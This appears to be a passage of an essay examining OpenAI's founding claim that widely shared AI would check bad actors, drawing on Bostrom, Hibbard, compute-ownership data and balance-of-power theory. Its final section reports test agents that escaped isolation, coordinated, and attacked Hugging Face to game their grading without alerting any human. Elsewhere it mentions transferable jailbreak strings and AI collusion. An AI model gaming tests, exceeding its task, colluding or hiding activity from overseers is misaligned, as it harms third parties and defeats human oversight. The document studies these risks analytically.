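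In a proposal published by Nanotechnology Now (2004), a novelist called the shields "seemingly suicidal", though he admitted that at first he could not suggest anything better. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had made a similar objection in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay for *Wired* in April 2000. He wrote that a shield strong enough to protect the biosphere might malfunction and attack it, like an immune system that turns on the body.

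Joy's essay is the clearest early statement of the case against distributing powerful technologies widely. He argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare materials or large plants. Knowledge alone might be enough, he wrote, for small groups or even individuals to cause mass destruction. He thought defences would come too late and be about as dangerous as the threat. He therefore proposed that humanity give up certain lines of research, which he called relinquishment.

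The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, replied in several essays and then at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that broad relinquishment would need something like a totalitarian state to enforce it and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He preferred narrow limits on particular dangers and heavy spending on defence. His favourite example was the computer virus. Anyone could write one without a licence, yet protective software had kept the damage tolerable.

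OpenAI's founders were closer to Kurzweil's side of the dispute, with two differences. Kurzweil wanted deliberate programmes to build defences, while Altman expected protection to follow from many people having AI. Kurzweil also made an exception for AI itself. He did not think any purely technical defence against a hostile superintelligence would work, because a greater intelligence would find its way round the precautions of a lesser one. In his example of computer viruses, by contrast, the people writing protective software were as clever as the virus writers and could keep issuing updates.

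The two men also agreed that some information should not be published. In October 2005 they wrote a joint article in the *New York Times* condemning the release of the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which they regarded as the design for a weapon of mass destruction. Despite his faith in defence, Kurzweil opposed making such a design available to every possible attacker.

### Open-source AI before OpenAI

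The closest forerunner of the distribution argument is *Open Source AI*, a short 2008 workshop paper by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard argued that people should worry not only about AI turning on humanity, but also about a small group using AI to take dictatorial control of everyone else. In his 2003 *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, he had objected to the plans of the Singularity Institute, an American group that wanted to design an AI reliably friendly to humans. He wrote that history "vividly teaches the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals."

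Hibbard's first reason for openness was to guard against corruption. People who build superhuman AI are in effect acting for all of humanity, and anyone who acts for others is tempted to serve themselves. The usual remedy is to let those others see what is being done on their behalf, which Hibbard took to include the design of the AI. His second reason was Raymond's "many eyes" argument. He doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly as it changed, so he thought the next best thing was for as many intelligent people as possible to search the design for flaws. Even if a proof were possible, proofs often contain mistakes, and open publication is the best way to find them. He also hoped openness would encourage cooperation in the political debate he expected.

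Hibbard raised the Dr. Evil question seven years before Levy did, noting that malicious or incompetent people might use an open design to build harmful AIs. He answered that benign and competent people should outcompete them, and that "good guy" AIs should work to prevent "bad guy" AIs. Altman gave Levy almost exactly the same answer. Unlike Altman, Hibbard also addressed timing. He expected slow progress up to human level, and perhaps years or decades more before any explosive growth, because a mind has to learn by interacting with the world. He also considered a counterexample, that humanity may have gained from keeping the details of nuclear and biological weapons secret. He rejected the comparison because those weapons are useful only for killing, so the elites who hold them have reason not to use them, whereas an elite that used AI selfishly would become richer and stronger.

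Unlike Altman, Hibbard relied on democratic governments to restrain bad actors. He argued that they had more resources than any other institution and would "win a race to the singularity" with an open design if an informed public pushed them. He wanted individuals to watch over the AI rather than each have their own. By 2016 he expected only a few large AIs, because few institutions could afford the compute (Hibbard, 2016, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*). He had little direct evidence for the benefits of openness. He had released Vis5D, a three-dimensional visualisation program, in 1989, and its users were so generous that none of his fears came true. He called this evidence anecdotal, and it is limited because few people would try to gain power with weather graphics.

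Two months before OpenAI's launch, Hibbard (2015), in *AI Development Should Be More Transparent*, repeated his call for openness. Despite the suggestive timing, no known evidence connects the paper to the founders' plans, which Altman and Musk had been discussing since May.

Around the end of 2010, commenters on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the risks of AI, argued about the same proposal. One thought the main danger was an organisation with dubious values getting far ahead, which secrecy made more likely. This commenter argued that sharing work would put well-intentioned developers on an equal footing and help them recognise one another, because giving away something valuable is a credible sign of good faith. Bad actors would get some of the code, but the other developers wouldn't help them. Another participant worried more about mistakes by well-intentioned developers than about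 the ambitions of bad actors, or in Bostrom's terms, more about the control problem than the political one.

An opponent objected that one careful team might wait to switch on a nearly finished AI, but if the code is published and many teams have it, the hastiest team decides for everybody. The advocate of openness replied that sharing makes it less likely that any party will get far ahead of the others.

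The opponent answered that open source would defend against a dominant bad actor only under four conditions, and gave each a probability:

- There is no point at which an AI's abilities suddenly explode (0.4).
- Sharing is enforced well enough that no bad organisation can add secret improvements to the open code (0.2).
- Competing AIs remain in a stable balance at every stage of their development (0.05).
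- Nobody can make an AI more powerful by taking less care that its goals stay fixed (0.5).

If the four conditions are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.2%. The figures are guesses, and the conditions probably aren't independent, since a sudden explosion in one AI's abilities would also upset the balance. The list is still more explicit than anything OpenAI's founders produced five years later. The advocate of openness thought some organisations would almost certainly keep secrets, but argued that sharing only had to make the balance of power more even than secrecy would. That claim is weaker than a guarantee of safety and easier to defend, and Altman made the same kind of claim to Levy.

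The advocate also argued that if the people running an open project behave badly, others can copy the code and carry on without them. The example was LibreOffice, which programmers had just created by copying the office suite OpenOffice because they didn't trust its new owner, Oracle. The opponent objected that having your own copy doesn't protect you from somebody else's AI. The advocate thought it does, because a good AI of your own helps you anticipate and prepare for attacks.

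Goertzel and Pitt wrote *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) from inside OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. They said their preference for openness was an intuition they could not prove. They distrusted "self-appointed elite groups", even saintly ones, and pointed out that secrecy fails when outsiders use force, leaders lose control of the group, or a member defects. They also considered the risk that terrorists would adapt open-source code. They noted that terrorists made little use of the dangerous knowledge already public, apparently because the people who join such groups can seldom turn published research into working technology. But they admitted that nobody knew how far this protection would extend. An AI able to do the engineering itself would presumably weaken it.

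Drawing on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, Goertzel and Pitt also suggested that if one member of a society of AIs started to go "off the rails", the others could correct it. Altman used the same phrase to Levy nearly four years later, but the idiom is too common to show that he had read their work. Goertzel and Pitt set conditions that Altman left out. The AIs would need roughly equal power and similar ethics, and they would do better if they could inspect one another's thinking. Goertzel and Pitt compared such a society to file-sharing networks and Bitcoin, which work properly only while most of the participating computers follow the rules.

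They also conceded that such a society gives no protection against a hard takeoff by one member whose ethics change as its intelligence grows, although the others might respond in time if they still controlled most of the resources. They discussed an "AGI Nanny", a single powerful AI that would police the world and forcibly prevent anyone from building more advanced AI too early. They saw serious practical obstacles and risks in the idea, but no reason in principle why it couldn't succeed.

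## Whether sharing the software shares the power

A published discovery in AI is no use to people who cannot turn it into a working system. If a laboratory publishes a better way to train an AI, readers need programmers to write the code, unless the laboratory also releases its own. Training takes data and a large number of chips, and running the resulting model takes more chips. Every step also requires someone who knows what to do when it doesn't work.

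The launch post covered only papers and code. Releasing the trained model helps outsiders much more, because they can skip the training. But they still need hardware to run it, and they don't gain the means to build its successor.

Skilled people were scarce as well. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a list of competitors' pay that Brockman sent Musk in February 2016. Facebook paid one researcher $800,000 a year and had verbally offered another about $1.25 million. OpenAI was offering recruits a salary of $175,000 and an annual bonus of $125,000. Publication eases this shortage a little, because people learn from papers. But Bostrom noted in his paper on openness that companies do their own research partly to build what economists call "absorptive capacity", the skill to keep up with the state of the art. A company or government without skilled researchers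 could read everything OpenAI published and gain little from it.

### Hardware or ideas as the bottleneck

Bostrom argued that if all AI developers had the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they would still differ mainly in compute and data. He found data hard to assess, because many important data sets were proprietary, many others were public, and it was unclear which kind would matter most. He was more definite about compute, which money can buy, many countries have, and governments can control to some extent. An algorithmic breakthrough is far less predictable and might come from a single small team. So if everyone shares algorithms, influence over advanced AI should follow existing wealth and state power.

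Bostrom pointed out that people have a reason to favour openness if they would rather see AI controlled by existing governments, elites and ordinary people, in proportion to their present wealth and power, than by whichever laboratory got lucky. But the launch post had promised AI "broadly and evenly distributed", and a distribution in proportion to wealth would not be even, though it might be broad.

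He also described a case in which openness has the opposite effect. Suppose the world already has more than enough computing power for superintelligence and lacks only the right algorithm, a situation called a hardware overhang. If researchers have published everything except one last insight, anybody could find that insight and win.

Bostrom illustrated this in a footnote with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. Building an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each idea comes to a researcher at random, at an average rate of *r* per year. The chance that a lone researcher still lacks a particular idea after *y* years is e^(−ry), so the chance of having it is *p* = 1 − e^(−ry), and the chance of having all *k* ideas is *p*^k. A group of *n* researchers who tell each other everything finds ideas *n* times as fast. Its chance of having a particular idea is *q* = 1 − e^(−rny), and of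 having them all, *q*^k. The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)^k times as likely to succeed as the individual.

For example, suppose each idea takes a lone researcher a century on average and everyone has ten years, so *ry* = 0.1. The group has ten members.

| Ideas still missing | Lone researcher succeeds | Group of ten succeeds | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.086% | 25% | 293 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.91% | 40% | 44 to 1 |
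| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 to 1 |

If all three ideas are secret and each party has to find them for itself, a group ten times the size has 293 times the chance of finding all three, because it gains a factor of 6.6 on each idea and the factors multiply. Once other people publish two of the ideas, the advantage falls to 6.6 to 1. This is a little less than the ratio of the group sizes because people in the larger group sometimes find the same idea. The rarer the idea, the less often this happens and the closer the advantage gets to ten to one. If all that matters is who finds the last idea first, the odds are exactly ten to one.

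Small competitors also benefit from their numbers. Suppose a hundred people, each working alone, compete against the same group of ten. If three ideas are missing, the chance that any of the hundred finds them all within the decade is about 8%, compared with 25% for the group. If one idea is missing, one of the hundred will find it before the group does in ten cases out of eleven. This result would be awkward for OpenAI's founders, who favoured openness to keep a small group from capturing the future, because here openness makes that more likely.

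The model leaves out computers because it assumes an overhang. If using the last idea takes a billion dollars' worth of chips, the hundred individuals cannot compete, whatever they discover. Bostrom therefore concluded that openness might strengthen or weaken the existing powers, depending on whether hardware or software turned out to be the bottleneck, and he thought this was unclear at the time.

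### Two opinions from early 2016

Scott Alexander had granted that slow progress would probably produce many AIs of roughly equal ability. In his reply of March 2016, Hibbard agreed that progress would be slow but did not expect the AIs to be equal. He expected hardware to be the constraint, because the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions had. Those institutions would then use their AI to earn money and spend it on making the AI more intelligent, so latecomers would fall further behind. He expected people to live in a world shaped by "a few large AIs".

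He still wanted the code to be open, because he thought the public would need to supervise those few. The cost of computing helped his case in one way, because an AI that needs an enormous computing centre is hard to hide, so governments could find Dr. Evil's secret project and stop it. He also reasoned that whoever won the race would already be using their computers fairly efficiently, which would leave little room for a sudden leap.

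Sutskever had taken the other view a month earlier. When Musk remarked that the missing concepts in AI did not sound very hard, Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas", and that top people produce such ideas. He said computers might also be too slow, but he could not tell. He wrote that massive clusters of machines were well worth having but played "a less important role".

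If he was right, OpenAI was giving away the scarcest ingredient of AI, and publication would have spread the power to build it. But then a single unscrupulous person with one good idea could also overtake everybody, as in Bostrom's scenario of the last insight. For their argument to hold, the founders needed ideas to be scarce enough that publishing them mattered, and AI to be expensive enough that nobody could win with one idea alone.

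### OpenAI's need for computers

Sutskever changed his mind within about sixteen months, for a technical reason. A large cluster used to be able to run many experiments at once but couldn't speed up a single big one, so a university group with good ideas could compete with Google. Then engineers learned to combine hundreds of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips usually used to train neural networks, in a single experiment. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger than before.

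In July he wrote that OpenAI had to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, had around 100,000. He thought several key ideas were still missing, but that researchers with enough hardware would find them, whereas "no amount of cleverness" would produce AGI on slow computers. This makes Bostrom's choice between hardware and software less clear-cut, because whoever owns the hardware is also likely to find the ideas.

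In the same emails, Sutskever reported on 20 July 2017 that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run an obstacle course, and had said so in its papers. Six months later, Karpathy warned Musk about such copying. This is only one case of who benefits from publication, and others certainly used the algorithm too, but the competitor the founders feared most could use it immediately.

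A laboratory that rents computers instead of buying them depends on their owner. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on condition that OpenAI promote Microsoft's products. Musk said this made him feel nauseous. He said he would rather have no contract, in which case Microsoft could "turn us off at any time" and OpenAI could leave at any time. Microsoft's next offer dropped the promotion requirement and let either side withdraw at any time.

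By 2018 Musk thought that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote in an email from the trial, which Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press quotes in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026). Sutskever told the jury that the founders began to discuss a for-profit company when they realised that "you need a big computer". Microsoft eventually paid, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, described what it built for OpenAI as "giant data centers, full of very expensive computers and networks". OpenAI was founded to spread AI widely, but it found that it needed one of the world's richest companies to stay in the field.

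### Who has the computers in 2026

The cost has grown far beyond what OpenAI expected. In 2017 Sutskever believed that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build AGI. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts compute and infrastructure spending by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023.

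Most of the world's AI chips belong to a few companies. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI counts each chip as a number of Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, based on its maximum speed, so the figures are only a rough guide to what the chips can do in practice. It also estimates that Google owned the most, largely because it designs its own chips, and that Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count by location instead of owner and report that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

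Bostrom thought that no single company was likely to acquire most of the world's computing power, and so far he has been right, since Google's share is about a quarter. But when he forecast that shared algorithms would align influence with existing wealth, he assumed that computing power was spread fairly widely, including across countries. The chips that matter for AI are not, so if influence follows them, it goes to a handful of companies and to the government that can regulate them.

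However, the companies that own chips are not always the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies. These leading developers therefore depend on their suppliers, several of which also compete with them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half. The rest runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and systems that recommend videos or choose advertisements, among other things.

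This is the strongest support for the distribution argument in the data on compute, but it may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. In a deliberately naive illustration from Epoch AI, the two start with 20% of the world's compute and grow theirs a third faster than the world total, which would give them about 80% within five years.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

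Compute alone does not determine how capable a company's models are. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many companies that release open weights as "compute-poor", and calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed models in ability.

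*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best open-weight models on 3 December 2026 with the first publicly available closed models to reach the same scores. The best overall, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index of ability, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, counting an open model as having caught up once the difference was too small to be statistically significant. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. An earlier Epoch analysis found an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025, so the gap has widened only slightly.

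These figures probably make the open models look better than they are. Their developers seem to tune them more aggressively to the public tests, and they do worse on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. The lag also varies by skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months in computer hacking and defence. Estimates of this kind go out of date quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous of these abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on important general tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight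 insurgency* (2026).

Followers can keep up with so little compute because copying an achievement is much easier than achieving it first. On Epoch AI's index, Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, scored 147 in July 2025 after a training run of an estimated 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Six months later Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with about 5.8 × 10^24, roughly one eighty-sixth as many. Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even a tenfold error would leave a large difference. Some people suspect that Chinese developers save effort by distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. According to the newsletter Interconnects, distillation contributed relatively little to Kimi K3, which came mostly from Moonshot scaling up familiar kinds of data, algorithms and architecture. If so, shared knowledge has made up for a lot of missing hardware, much as the founders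 hoped.

But the lag measures how soon others match what a richer laboratory has already shown to be possible. A few months hardly matter if AI improves slowly, but in a hard takeoff they could decide the outcome. Even a constant lag can mean a growing difference in capability. Bogaart and colleagues find that the best models have improved faster since late 2024, so a three-month lag now represents more progress than it used to.

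The comparisons also include only models that the public can use. Epoch AI warns that leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and Raschka adds that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch's list does include Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, but marks it as unreleased and gives it no score. If a laboratory uses a model internally for three months before selling access to it, an outsider who is 93 days behind the public version is about half a year behind the laboratory. Nobody outside knows how long the delay usually is. Musk defined "AI superpower" as abilities that others lack, and one would expect to find such abilities in unreleased models.

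### Having the model and having the machines

Anyone can download the best open-weight models, but few people can run them at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 35 of them just to hold the model. Stronger compression would reduce that number, but the model still would not fit on a single H100.

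Individuals have two ways around this. They can wait for smaller models to catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the best models of a year or less before. Or they can pay a hosting company to run the large model for them, as most serious users seem to do. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for programmers was handling at the end of March. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that open models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks.

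A customer of Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, depends on someone else's computers, just as a customer of OpenAI does. But any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model, so if one host turns a customer away, the customer can go to another. No single company can withdraw the model from everyone, so publishing the weights takes some power away from their maker.

Sharing the software doesn't equalise how much AI each party can put to work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using compute equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. That many H100s could hold about 48,000 copies of Kimi K3. A small company with 35 H100s could hold one copy, which would be as capable as each of the 48,000.

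## How many similar AIs were supposed to restrain a bad one

Altman answered the Dr. Evil question by comparing AIs to people. Most humans are good and together restrain the few who are not, he argued, so many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor in the same way. Three months later, a fact-checker for *Wired* asked Brockman whether putting the most sophisticated AI into as many hands as possible was the best protection against a "too-smart AI in private hands" that might "unleash itself on the world for malicious ends". Brockman's draft reply, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, was similar to Altman's: many agents with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check". Musk replied "Sounds good" when Brockman sent him the draft.

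The fact-checker's question treated an AI in a bad actor's hands and an AI that unleashes itself as one danger, although the second is no longer in anybody's hands. Brockman replied only about bad actors and didn't say whether his "agents" were AIs, people, or people equipped with AIs. Musk seems to have meant people equipped with AIs. In Fox Business' *Musk Issues Warning About 'Super AI'*, he imagines that everyone has an AI agent and that "the collective will of others can overcome that bad actor".

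None of the three men described how the other AIs would overcome a bad one. If someone set an AI to do serious harm, somebody else would have to notice, and the others would have to be strong enough to stop it and willing to try. They would also have to act together, or at least not get in each other's way, and stop it before the harm was done.

### Noticing, and then doing something about it

Misuse is easiest to notice when the AI runs on someone else's computers, because a company that sells access to a model can look at what its customers do with it. Nobody is watching a person who has downloaded a model and runs it privately. So the kind of sharing that spreads AI most thoroughly also does the most to hide its misuse. (Very large projects are an exception, as Hibbard pointed out.)

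Brockman's condition of "about the same capabilities" concerns strength, so equally good models do not meet it if one party can run far more copies than another. The good majority can make up for this only if it pools its resources and defending does not take far more of them than attacking.

Owners' willingness to stop a bad actor is harder to take for granted. Stopping one takes money and computing time and may attract retaliation, while everyone benefits whether they helped or not, so each owner has a reason to leave the job to somebody else. OpenAI's ideal of AI as an extension of its owner's will makes this worse, because such an AI does nothing about Dr. Evil until its owner tells it to. An AI that pursued other people's AIs on its own initiative would make a better guardian, but it would no longer fit that ideal.

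People willing to stop a bad actor also have to agree on who that is. The Dr. Evil example makes this look easy because it names the villain in advance. In most real conflicts, each side regards the other as the aggressor, and evenly distributed AI would equip both.

Time is also a problem. A police investigation takes weeks, and a coalition of states may take years to form. If an AI can do great damage within minutes, the defenders' AIs have to respond before their owners understand what is happening, so people are supervising neither side.

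### Who contains Dr. Evil in human societies

Ordinary people do fairly little to contain criminals themselves and mostly call the police. A state pays officers to look for crimes and act on them whether or not they have a personal interest, and its courts decide who is guilty. The police also have much more force than almost any criminal. A burglar faces an organisation rather than a crowd of householders who are each about as strong as he is. Altman's analogy therefore partly supports concentrated power, so long as that power answers to the public.

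Altman could reply that the good majority supports the police. Citizens report crimes, serve on juries and vote governments out, and no police force can control a population that refuses to cooperate. That is true, and public support might be enough if advanced AI reached the police at least as soon as it reached criminals. But then people's safety would depend on a well-equipped public authority rather than on AI that is "evenly distributed".

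On Slate Star Codex, Alexander argued that governments already restrain bad actors, as OpenAI wanted many AIs to do. A government that saw someone becoming even a quarter as powerful as itself would probably step in. To avoid being stopped, an AI user would have to become more powerful than the American military before anyone could react. That would take a hard takeoff, and if AIs could grow so fast and still obey Dr. Evil, Alexander wrote, "we shouldn't be giving him all our research". His argument works better against a would-be ruler than against a mass murderer, who doesn't need that much power, and it doesn't help if the government is the bad actor.

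Human villains are also restrained by their need for accomplices. A dictator depends on soldiers, clerks and engineers, any of whom may refuse an order or inform on him. AIs that replace these people remove this restraint, unless the AIs also refuse or inform.

### What balance-of-power theory claims

Relations between states are a closer model than city life for a world of rival AIs that nobody governs, because states have no police force above them. According to balance-of-power theory, a state cannot count on anyone else to protect it, so when one state becomes strong enough to threaten the others, they arm themselves or form alliances against it. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that this does not depend on any state having good intentions, only on states wanting to survive and having no authority over them.

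The theory thus assumes less about human nature than Altman did, but the expected benefit is also different. Hedley Bull gave a classic account in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He defined a balance of power as a situation in which no one power is "preponderant and can lay down the laws to others", as quoted in reading notes on the Saass22 Wiki. According to the same notes, Bull thought its chief function was to preserve the system of states, not peace, and that this could require war.

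Bull did credit the balance of power with preventing a world empire, and local balances with keeping some weaker states from being absorbed by stronger ones. Little (2014) explains in *Hedley Bull's The Anarchical Society* that Bull also thought the balance underpinned the other institutions of international order, including diplomacy and international law. But small states benefit only when their survival suits the large ones. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up all of Poland between 1772 and 1795, each taking a share partly to keep the others from gaining on it.

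Applied to AI, the theory supports about half of what OpenAI's founders hoped for. They feared an AI dictatorship, and a balance of power works against that. It gives much less protection from a Dr. Evil who wants to cause harm without ruling anybody, because states balance against strength and may ignore even extreme cruelty that does not threaten them. The theory also offers little reassurance to most individuals. The powers in the balance would be whoever had the largest computing centres, and everyone else would be at their mercy, much as Poland was at the mercy of its stronger neighbours.

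States also don't always balance when they should. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that another would stop Germany, which the political scientist John Mearsheimer calls buck-passing. In ancient China the state of Qin conquered its six remaining rivals one by one between 230 and 221 BC, after their repeated alliances against it had broken up.

### Whether the AIs would obey

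The argument so far assumes that AIs do what their users want. Musk was inconsistent about how safe this assumption was. SiliconANGLE's *The power of AI should “not be concentrated in the hands of a few”* (2016) reports him saying in June 2016 that if people created a digital superintelligence that "exceeds us all by a lot", it was very important that it be benign. He had already played down this worry in an interview for Werner Herzog's documentary *Lo and Behold*, which premiered that January. He said there that the biggest risk was not that AI would develop a will of its own but that "it will follow the will of people that establish its utility function", meaning the formula that defines what the AI tries to maximise. Fortune (2016), which obtained a clip of the interview, summarises his example as investment funds whose AIs incite a war.

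Musk presented this as a danger from people, but it is also a failure to control the AI. He said that the outcome could be bad even if the intent was benign. A fund manager who asks for profits does not normally want a war, so an AI that starts one has followed the instruction without doing what its user wanted. If AIs behave like this, giving them to mostly good people does not ensure that most of the AIs will act well.

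Musk's remedy was to merge people with AI. In *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, Altman (2016) asked him that September what a good future with AI would look like. Musk said the best alternative he could think of was to spread the technology widely and combine it with a fast connection between the brain and the computer. If anyone who wished could merge with AI in this way, "then we solve the control problem as well", since there would be no separate AI to fear because "we are the AI, collectively." The remedy depended on a device that did not exist and that would also be open to malicious people. Musk did not say what would keep widely shared AIs obedient in the meantime.

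In his paper on openness, Bostrom considered the more ordinary version of the idea, in which other AIs, "presumably under human control", might restrain an AI whose controls had failed. He called this "quite problematic" as an argument for openness and gave several reasons.

AIs may keep each other in check without helping people. No single human was dominant when modern humans shared the planet with Neanderthals and other hominid species. Bostrom observed that competition among modern humans did little to help those other species prosper in the long run.

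The AIs might also fail together. If they are copies or slight modifications of one template, they may all contain the same flaw. Openness makes this more likely, because laboratories that can use published code have less reason to invent their own.

Altman's argument depends on AIs failing independently, and publishing code makes their failures less independent. Suppose there are eleven AIs, each with a 10% chance of turning against its users. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one AI goes wrong is 1 − 0.9^11, or 69%, but the chance that six or more do is only about 0.03%, so the good AIs would almost certainly outnumber the bad ones. If all eleven instead share a design and fail together or not at all, the chance of any failure falls to 10%, but a failure leaves no good AIs to restrain the bad ones.

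Even AIs from separate developers can share flaws. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which described strings of text that could defeat a model's safety training. They devised the strings using open-weight models, but the strings also worked, to varying degrees, on commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

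(If having many AIs does help with control, Bostrom added, it might be better for one developer to make them all, because that developer could ensure that they were evenly matched. Its AIs would probably be more alike, however, and so more prone to fail together.)

A group of AIs can also cause a disaster when each one works as intended. Bostrom's example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. American regulators reported that a large automated sale had met a market full of fast trading programs. In one 14-second stretch, these programs traded more than 27,000 futures contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200, so they were mostly passing the contracts back and forth. The programs were numerous and belonged to competing firms, but futures prices kept falling until the exchange's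 safety mechanism halted trading for all of them for five seconds.

More advanced AIs might combine on purpose. Bostrom thought they might coordinate in different or more effective ways than people can, and cited research on programs that read one another's code. Such a program can cooperate with exactly those programs whose code shows that they will cooperate in return, so cooperation doesn't depend on trust. Goertzel and Pitt had wanted AIs to be able to inspect each other's thinking so that they could correct one another. The same ability would make it easier for them to form a coalition against people. Even if some balance did prevent every AI and every coalition from harming human interests, Bostrom saw no clear reason to be confident that it would last.

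### AIs that compete for customers

Bostrom also made the best case he could for the other side. He started by supposing that AIs with the same design can still make each other safer if they have different goals. Separate developers would naturally give their AIs different goals, but a single developer would not, because an AI with somebody else's goal no longer works purely in its maker's interest. The result might be a world of many AIs, none strong enough to seize control alone or in a coalition. They would have to compete for human customers and investors by offering favourable deals, as companies do.

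This is more plausible than Altman's version in one respect, because the AIs only have to want people's business and don't have to be good or seek out bad actors. But companies offer their customers good terms partly because the law stops them from taking the money. Bostrom questioned how long the balance would last, and how humans would fare, without a state powerful enough to regulate the competing AIs and enforce the law. Such a state would presumably have to be stronger than any of the AIs it regulated, so even the most attractive picture of a world without a dominant power would include one, though it could be democratic.

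Without such a state, Bostrom suggested, the world might look more like Europe in the 17th century. The AIs would be like the stronger states, and human populations like the small principalities that hoped to be safe by siding with whichever coalition was winning. Many German principalities survived the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), but foreign armies marched back and forth across them, and the population of the Holy Roman Empire fell by perhaps a fifth.

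Competition for customers can also fail without any agreement between the competitors. In a 2020 article in the *American Economic Review*, Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to and they could not communicate. Human customers would do badly if the AIs that were supposed to compete for them behaved the same way.

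### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 many AIs had the chance to restrain one another, and almost none did. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents, AIs that carry out long tasks by themselves, on computer security exercises, and intended to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Roughly 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks because of an oversight in the test, and were trying to get a passing grade anyway. Most of the attackers joined in to find out how the grading worked.

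The agents had much of what they needed to restrain one another. They could see what the others were doing, and most were copies of the same model, so none was far more capable than the rest. They divided up work, sometimes called halts that others respected, and could change course within hours. But they used these abilities to help with the attack. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. Their written reasoning often acknowledged that this was outside their assigned task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

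METR found that agents freely shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and that some risked their own grades so that others could learn something. They had largely overcome the tendency to leave the work to others, which is one of the main obstacles to mutual restraint, but they did so to help the attack.

There were a few exceptions. METR describes one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another restrained a fellow agent on a side issue by vetoing its proposal to email an outside researcher for access to data, and the fellow agent accepted the veto. METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some treated it as outside their task, while others saw no obvious channel and did not look for one. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that this "near-total aversion" to telling a human shocked many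 observers. The attack ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

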